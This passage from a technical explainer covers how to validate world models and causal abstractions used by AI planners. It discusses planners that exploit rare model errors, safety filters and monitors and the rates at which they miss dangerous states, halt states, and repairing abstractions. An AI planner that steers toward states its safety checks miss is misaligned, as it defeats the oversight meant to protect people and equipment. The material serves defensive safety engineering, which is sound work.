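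Aguilar Martín measured the consequences using a simulated cart on a track. A small reward lies to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. The cart's world model is exact except that it omits the wall. The acceptance test compares the model with the simulator on random runs, so the model passes if no run touches the wall.

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 tests all miss it | Tests needed to find it with 95% probability |
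|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 21 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 67 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 262 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 1,247 |

A planner using the faulty model drove into the wall in every episode at every wall position, because the model predicted that the cart would coast through to the larger reward. With the wall at 8, its average return was 0.02, while the same planner with the correct model went left and earned 17.77. A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because the model made no errors away from the wall.

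Average accuracy can hide errors in a rare regime even when the tests include it. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model wrote a program to simulate a board game, and a planner used the program to choose its moves. The program lacked a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The program passed its acceptance test with 100% accuracy and was right about at least 98% of the states that the planner visited. Yet the planner won 40.4% of its games, while a planner with the full rules won 49.5%.

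Engineers can find these gaps by listing the regimes they know from the system's design and counting how many tests entered each one. A regime that no tests, or almost none, entered is a gap. Regimes missing from the design documents won't appear on the list.

### When deployment differs from testing

The limit on the failure rate after a clean test run applies to states drawn in the same way as the tests. It can carry over to deployment if investigators know how much more likely each state has become. Suppose that deployment makes no state more than 50 times as likely as it was in testing. The probability of reaching a failing state is the sum of the probabilities of all such states, and each term grows by a factor of at most 50, so the sum does too:

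P(failure in deployment) ≤ 50 × P(failure in testing)

A limit of 0.1% in testing therefore becomes 5% in deployment. To get 0.1% in deployment, the investigators need a limit of 0.002% in testing, which takes about 150,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000.

The factor of 50 is an assumption, and a planner can easily exceed it. When the wall was at position 10, 0.24% of random runs touched it and all of the planner's runs did, a factor of more than 400. The factor is infinite for a state that testing could never produce, such as (1,0) when operators always throw both switches together.

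*Certify or Refuse* (2026) calculates how large a share of states can come from regions without test data before a guarantee becomes impossible. Suppose a check must accept at least 80% of states, and at most 5% of the accepted ones may fail. If 24% of the states in deployment come from an untested region, the check can accept the other 76% but must also accept 4% from that region. If all the states in that 4% fail, they make up 5% of the accepted states, which is exactly the limit. With a larger untested share, no method can give a valid guarantee, however many tests investigators run elsewhere. The calculation assumes that the abstraction never fails in the tested region, so the real limit is usually lower. A planner with no minimum acceptance rate can avoid the problem by rejecting more states, but it may then have few actions left.

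Reweighting old tests to match new conditions requires knowing the ratio between the old and new distributions. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) considers a power grid where a controller decides how the grid operates and a fast model predicts which single-component failures would overload other lines. Nobody knows the ratio there, because the controller's decisions determine which states arise. The paper instead checks a fresh sample from actual operation. For a planner, the sample should come from what the current planner proposes, as with conformal calibration.

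### How planners exploit model errors

A planner tends to pick over-optimistic forecasts, so an error that is rare among a model's predictions can affect every choice the planner makes. If a model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one action in a thousand, a planner that compares all thousand will choose that action every time.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this with published world models that predict the results of actions from images. Their planner used the cross-entropy method. It sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated. In a task where an agent must pass through a door in a wall, the planner's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the plans' predicted results kept improving.

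By round 30, the planner's plan failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Tian and colleagues ran the same test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of such problems. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a long search does not always do harm.

The error in the door task came from the training data, where the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model's error on its validation data looked normal, but the planner exploited the conflict with oversized actions. Correcting the positions and retraining raised success from 39% to 82%. Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success only to 52%. Limiting them this way didn't reduce the share of lost problems on a robot-arm task, where the planner combined ordinary actions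 into sequences that the model mispredicted.

A membership test that uses only the forecast would probably miss these failures. Tian and colleagues measured the distance from each plan's predicted final state to the nearest training example. That distance separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 for the door and 0.46 for the robot arm. The planner had selected the failing plans because their forecasts ended at the goal, which is close to the training examples.

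Comparing the forecast with the actions worked better. A small network estimates which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from those estimates. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. But on one task where this kind of failure was rare, the penalty lowered success from 67% to 52%, so it is worth measuring how often the failure occurs before adding the penalty.

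Earlier evidence suggested that some planners are safer than others. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the cross-entropy method with a planner that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the actions most improve the predicted result. In a maze, the gradient planner's predicted results kept improving while its real ones did not. The cross-entropy method showed practically no such gap. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems for this method on a maze task, so the different conclusions seem to come from the choice of task.

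Some plans fail because of the planner rather than the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a "search error" if another planner with the same model, goal and computing budget would have avoided it. Some of the failures on the door task may be search errors, since stopping the search early avoids many of them. Validation results therefore depend on the planner as well as the model, and a new planner, or a longer search with the old one, can reach errors that the tests didn't cover.

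The same thing happens when a policy learns inside a world model. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe robot policies that earn rewards for grasps that succeed in the model's generated video but fail in reality. As the policy changes, its actions also move away from the data used to train the model. So they collected 1,500 runs with the original policy and another 1,000 after it had improved, and retrained the model on the new runs.

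These experiments concern errors in learned world models, and nobody appears to have repeated them with a planner that searches a causal abstraction. But such a planner also chooses actions by their predicted results, so it should favour actions whose results the high-level model wrongly predicts to be good or harmless.

### Searching for counterexamples

Investigators can use the same kind of search to find failures before deployment, by looking for a state in the validated set and an allowed intervention that together make the mismatch as large as possible.

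*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested three published circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a particular task. It ranked inputs by how far each circuit's output differed from the full network's. The circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence failed on a significant fraction of inputs, and the worst cases pointed to particular subtasks that the circuit did not explain.

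When both models are differentiable, gradients can guide the search. Agrawal and colleagues shift states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases a world model's prediction error, and use the results as training data. An investigator could use the same step to increase the mismatch between a low-level and a high-level model.

A trusted planner can also help find failures. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information and a faulty program for inferring the hidden state. The program passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, but the planner that relied on it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner produced four failed checks. A systematic search that didn't use the trusted planner found the fault after examining 17 states. The game was tiny and designed for the purpose, and in larger games the computation needed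 for such a search can grow exponentially.

A search can miss a counterexample. Formal verification can close this gap by proving an upper limit on the mismatch over a whole neighbourhood of states. Ladner and Althoff combine the two methods. The worst mismatch an attack finds is a lower limit on the largest mismatch, and the verifier proves an upper limit. If the upper limit is within the tolerance, so is the mismatch at every state in that neighbourhood, and no grid of tests is needed. However, the method handles only one layer of a language model at a time. In one layer of GPT-2, it could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under the changes in wording they considered.

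### When the system has changed

All the evidence so far describes the system as it was during validation. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed a language model through further training on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks. At each stage the researchers found a circuit that accounted for most of the model's behaviour, but the circuit's components and connections changed during training. An abstraction map that reads particular hidden units may therefore become wrong even as the network gets better at the task.

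Monitoring the inputs cannot detect such a change if the inputs look the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and changed the correct outcomes without changing the inputs. Comparing old and new inputs gave no information about the change. Monitoring the outcomes was slow and detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

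The simplest sign that a neural network has changed is a new version number or a different checksum, a short code computed from the weights. A physical system has no checksum, so engineers have to repeat some of the old tests and choose them carefully. Suppose the corrected chain from X1 passed at all four switch settings, and an electrician later swapped the cables of the two switches. Repeating the tests at (0,0) and (1,1) would give the same results as before. Only a test at (0,1) or (1,0) would show that X2 now controls the pump.

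## What to do when the check fails, and how to judge that it works

When a check rejects a predicted state, the planner cannot use the high-level prediction and has five main options for what to do next.

| Response | Main cost | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | The task makes no progress | Stopping or waiting causes harm |
| Use the low-level model | Computing time | The low-level model is wrong at that state, or its answer comes too late |
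| Treat the protected variable as possibly affected | The planner avoids harmless actions | The high-level model is also wrong about other variables |
| Repair the abstraction | Development work and new tests | The planner uses the repaired version before anyone has tested it |
| Test the state and enlarge the validated set | Many low-level runs | The test itself could do damage, or the set grows further than the results justify |

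What to do next depends on why the check rejected the state, so the check should report the reason. If the abstraction failed tests near the state, it needs repair. If nobody has tested it nearby, it makes sense to test it there. If the forecast of the state was too uncertain, falling back on the low-level model won't help much, because the forecast came from that model.

Treating a protected variable as possibly affected is less restrictive than refusing the action. At (1,0), the planner would drop the assumption that flipping X1 does not affect the pump, and record the pump as "on or off". It would then avoid the flip while an engineer is working on the pipes but allow it afterwards. In a long plan, the uncertainty spreads to everything that depends on the pump. The planner also still relies on the high-level model for all the other variables, without evidence that the model is right about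 them at that state.

Enlarging the validated set lets in some states where the abstraction fails, by chance. Suppose a planner submits 1,000 states where the abstraction fails, but only under 5% of the interventions. A test of 30 random interventions misses the failure with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5%, so about 215 of these states would join the set, and the planner could return to them without failing the check.

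### Stopping safely

Refusing to flip X1 does little harm if the pump is off and should stay off. But if the pump cools a machine that is about to overheat, refusing to start it could destroy the machine. The planner should therefore also predict what happens if it does nothing.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, give a condition under which refusal is safe. Their planner steers a ball through a small maze, and the ball brakes whenever a filter refuses an action. A state is recoverable if braking from there brings the ball safely to rest without a collision. Braking in a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so a refusal there is always safe. The filter is meant to reject any action that would lead to a state that isn't recoverable.

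A walking robot can't brake like this, because it may fall if it freezes mid-stride. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) instead switches the robot to a separate balancing policy if it predicts an unrecoverable state or its prediction is too uncertain. Under the strongest pushes, confident predictions of failure came on average 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for a protective reflex, but not for a human to decide what to do.

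Some systems devise a fallback when they need one. FORTRESS, described in the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), does this with large pretrained AI models. It treats a new fallback as safe if the fallback stays away from known failure states, which is weak evidence of safety in a regime where nobody has recorded any failures.

### Halt states

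Refusal can also be part of planning. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed a method for learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings:

1. Learn a model of the system from the recordings.
2. Label each combination of state and action "known" if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed, and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Change the model so that every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large penalty and no exit.
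4. Find the best policy in the changed model.

For any policy, the total reward predicted by the changed model is approximately a lower limit on the real total, so the planner gains nothing by exploiting errors in unknown regions. MOReL matched or beat the best earlier results on 12 of 20 benchmark tasks. Its drawback is that it treats some combinations as "unknown" even though the model is accurate there, because nobody can guarantee that accuracy.

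The theory also shows when this caution is expensive. Let R be the largest possible reward per step, and let each step count γ times as much as the one before. Let T be the step at which the best possible policy first enters unknown territory. Apart from errors that shrink with more data or better planning, MOReL's policy falls short of the best one by at most:

[2R / (1 − γ)] × E[γᵀ]

The first factor is the entire range of possible total rewards, so E[γᵀ] is the share of that range at risk. With γ = 0.99, this share is 90% if T is 10 and 0.7% if T is 500. The guarantee is therefore almost useless if the best plan soon reaches untested states, as it often will when the validated set is small.

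Newer methods still use this construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run at an unreliable transition and gives a reward of zero from then on. Zero is a penalty only if the planner could otherwise expect positive rewards. If every step has a negative reward, the planner could do better by ending the run this way, so the ending needs a negative reward too.

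MOReL halts only inside the planning model. This trains the policy to avoid unknown states, but it doesn't specify what to do if a gust of wind pushes the real system into one.

### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter works while the system is running. It uses a world model's compressed internal state, z, to check each action that a task policy proposes, and replaces unsafe actions with those of a backup policy. Its safety value V(z) measures how close the system will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

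V(z) = min{ m(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here m(z) is the safety margin at z, which is negative when z is a failure state, and z′ is the predicted next state. V is negative if there is even a single failure the system can't avoid, however far ahead.

If the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action ends well, V will be too high. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with UNISafe, a filter that treats unreliable predictions as failures. If an ensemble of predictors disagrees by more than a threshold, the margin becomes negative, so the backup policy learns to steer away from such transitions in advance. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on normal data, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. If even the backup action leads to high disagreement, the robot halts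 and asks for human help.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter was tested on 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

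UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the actions. Using a cruder score that does not separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness prevented slightly more failures but left many more tasks unfinished. That is worthwhile only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task.

Cao and Bansal argue that a failure should count differently from an unfinished task, because failures are irreversible, whereas the task can still be continued. After every step, their filter compares the predicted internal state with the one inferred from new observations. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest safety value within that radius. It doesn't avoid states merely because they are unfamiliar. When a real robot arm received out-of-date camera images, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best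 competing filter. Searching for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step.

The formal guarantee is weak at the simulation settings. It ensures that, with 95% probability, the real error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and on at most about 30% in a very long run. The filter also reacts only after an error, which is too late if the first wrong action starts the pump.

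*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) presents ACoFi, which adjusts the switching threshold during operation and did better than fixed thresholds in the paper's own tests. But ACoFi measures error by comparing the safety value with a target computed from the same learned quantities, so the measured error can stay low even when those quantities are wrong. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, it stayed at zero for several steps after the simulated car sped up, and the car crashed.

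### Repairing the abstraction

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a standard way to repair an abstraction that is too coarse. It comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe the loop:

1. Group the low-level states into abstract states. Allow a transition between two groups if any member of the first can move to any member of the second.
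2. Check whether the abstract model satisfies the required property. If it does, so does the real design, and the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample, a sequence of abstract states that violates the property, and look for a matching sequence in the low-level model. If there is one, report a real error.
4. If there is none, the counterexample is spurious. Find the first point where the low-level model can't follow it, split the abstract state there, and return to step 2.

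For example, a traffic light changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If an abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", the change from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", so the abstract light could repeat that step forever and never turn red. The low-level light always returns to red, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the error.

Step 1 guarantees that the abstract model includes everything the real design can do, so its mistakes are always false alarms. The panel's chain lacks this guarantee, since it predicted that the pump would stay off and the pump started. To use this method, the investigator first has to replace the chain's single prediction with a list of every outcome the states in a group can produce.

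Suppose the groups are "X2 off" and "X2 on", and the panel starts at (0,0). Each group contains one setting in which the pump runs and one in which it doesn't. If the planner considers flipping X2 alone, the abstract model gives a warning that the pump may start, because it runs at (1,1). In the low-level model, the pump stays off at (0,1), so the warning is spurious, and the procedure splits the group into (0,1) and (1,1). If the planner considers flipping X1 alone, the warning is correct because the pump runs at (1,0) in the low-level model, so the planner rejects the action.

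Further false alarms would split the other group too. The procedure splits groups but never merges them, so it would end with four groups, although two, "X1 off" and "X1 on", would be enough. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes even one counterexample is NP-hard, so they use a faster approximate method. With it, they abstracted 144 variables of a Fujitsu chip design and found a subtle error after three refinements. Two versions of an existing tool had been unable to verify the design.

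Two other papers suggest which groups of low-level states to split and how. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) can choose the group with the widest range of probabilities of reaching a target, such as 0.2 to 0.9. With a protected variable as the target, this would pick the group whose members differ most in risk. *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2025) splits groups whose members behave too differently, either by halving the range of every variable or by clustering similar states. Halving the ranges of ten variables turns one group into 1,024, so clustering is more practical in large systems.

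In a learned world model, nobody can check every member of a group, so the guarantee from step 1 no longer holds. A failed test still shows which states τ should separate.

The panel is based on a model from the forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, where a commenter proposes keeping the chain and adding the condition X1 = X2. This is enough for a planner that always flips both switches together, but a planner that will flip just one needs the repair.

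After a repair, investigators can rescore old test runs without repeating them if they saved the complete low-level states. But they also need to run new tests on the repaired version.

### Reviewing the check

A reviewer who did not build the check can test it as follows:

1. List the regimes in which the system operates, such as each combination of switch positions.
2. Leave out one regime, build the check and set its threshold without it, and test the check there. Repeat this for every regime.
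3. Separately, test the final check on new random states from all regimes.
4. At each test state, find out by a direct test whether the abstraction holds. Count accepted states where it fails separately from rejected states where it holds.
5. Run the planner with the check switched on, and record what happens to the system.

Holding out whole regimes reveals errors that holding out random runs misses. Suppose investigators have tested the panel's chain at all four settings but build the check without the results from (1,0). The other results are successes at (0,0) and (1,1) and a failure at (0,1). The rule "reject if X2 is on and X1 is off" fits all three but wrongly accepts (1,0). If the investigators had held out random runs instead, they would have built the check using other runs at (1,0), and the reviewer wouldn't see how it handles a new setting.

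An evaluation should also report the miss rate for each type of failure. Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, which were those that would hit a wall or a movable block. The filter that used the planner's internal state accepted 1.8% of all dangerous actions but 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The internal-state filter classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. A filter with a separately trained image encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

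If a check raises many false alarms, the cause may be the variables it reads. Mootz and colleagues measure this by dividing internal states and actions into cells of similar cases. The overlap is the fraction of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous case. A filter that accepts or rejects each cell as a whole must reject all of these safe cases to catch every dangerous case in the data. The overlap was about 96% for the planner's internal state and 45% for the separate encoder. For a check on the panel that reads only X2, it is 100% whatever the threshold, because each value of X2 covers one setting where the chain works and one where it fails.

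### Ten thousand predicted states

Suppose a planner predicts 10,000 states, and 100 of them lie outside the holding set. The check catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It therefore catches 95 bad states, misses 5, and raises 495 false alarms, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to them. If a low-level run takes one second, running one for each false alarm takes about eight minutes. If the planner refuses the action each time, it rejects 495 good actions. A human who reviews every alarm will find that five out of six are false and may start to ignore the alarms.

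The 95% detection rate is also uncertain. If it comes from a test on 100 bad states, the true miss rate could be from about 2% to 11%, at 95% confidence. The reviewer knows the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, because it comes from 9,900 states, but false alarms are less dangerous than misses.

All these numbers change if the planner seeks out states where the abstraction fails. In the second row below, the planner reaches twenty times as many bad states, but the check still catches 95% of them. In the third row, it reaches only 100 bad states, but the check catches this kind 20% of the time.

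| Case | Bad states | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accepted states that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| More bad states | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 83% | 1.3% |
| Harder bad states | 100 | 20 | 80 | 495 | 4% | 0.8% |

The share of alarms that are real is a poor measure of safety. It rises sharply when bad states become more common, even though the planner then accepts twenty times as many of them as before. When bad states are harder to detect, almost every alarm is false, which could tempt engineers to loosen a check that already misses most of them.

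Even the original five misses can do disproportionate harm when a planner selects the accepted action with the best forecast. Suppose the 10,000 predictions come from 100 decisions with 100 possible actions each. If the five missed states belong to different decisions and each wrongly has the best forecast, the planner picks all five. Bad states then make up 0.05% of the accepted predictions but 5% of the planner's choices. If the same predictions came from ten decisions with 1,000 actions each, up to half the decisions could go wrong.

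### Running the check with the planner

Mootz and colleagues ran the same planner with each of their filters. The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's internal state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
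| Internal state trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact position of ball and block | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

All the filters had the same target miss rate, yet two of them stopped the planner in most episodes. With the separate encoder, the planner succeeded as often as with no filter, but it had more wall collisions than with the other filters, about nine in 150 episodes. These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit also applies only to random actions like those in the calibration data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the planner's own actions for future work.

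In such a trial, the reviewer should judge each accepted prediction by the state that the system actually reaches. Berger and colleagues found that long forecasts can drift back towards familiar states while the real system goes elsewhere. Scoring the check only on the forecasts would count its acceptance of these predictions as correct. If a real trial could injure someone, the reviewer has to use a simulator, preferably one that the planner's low-level model did not learn from.
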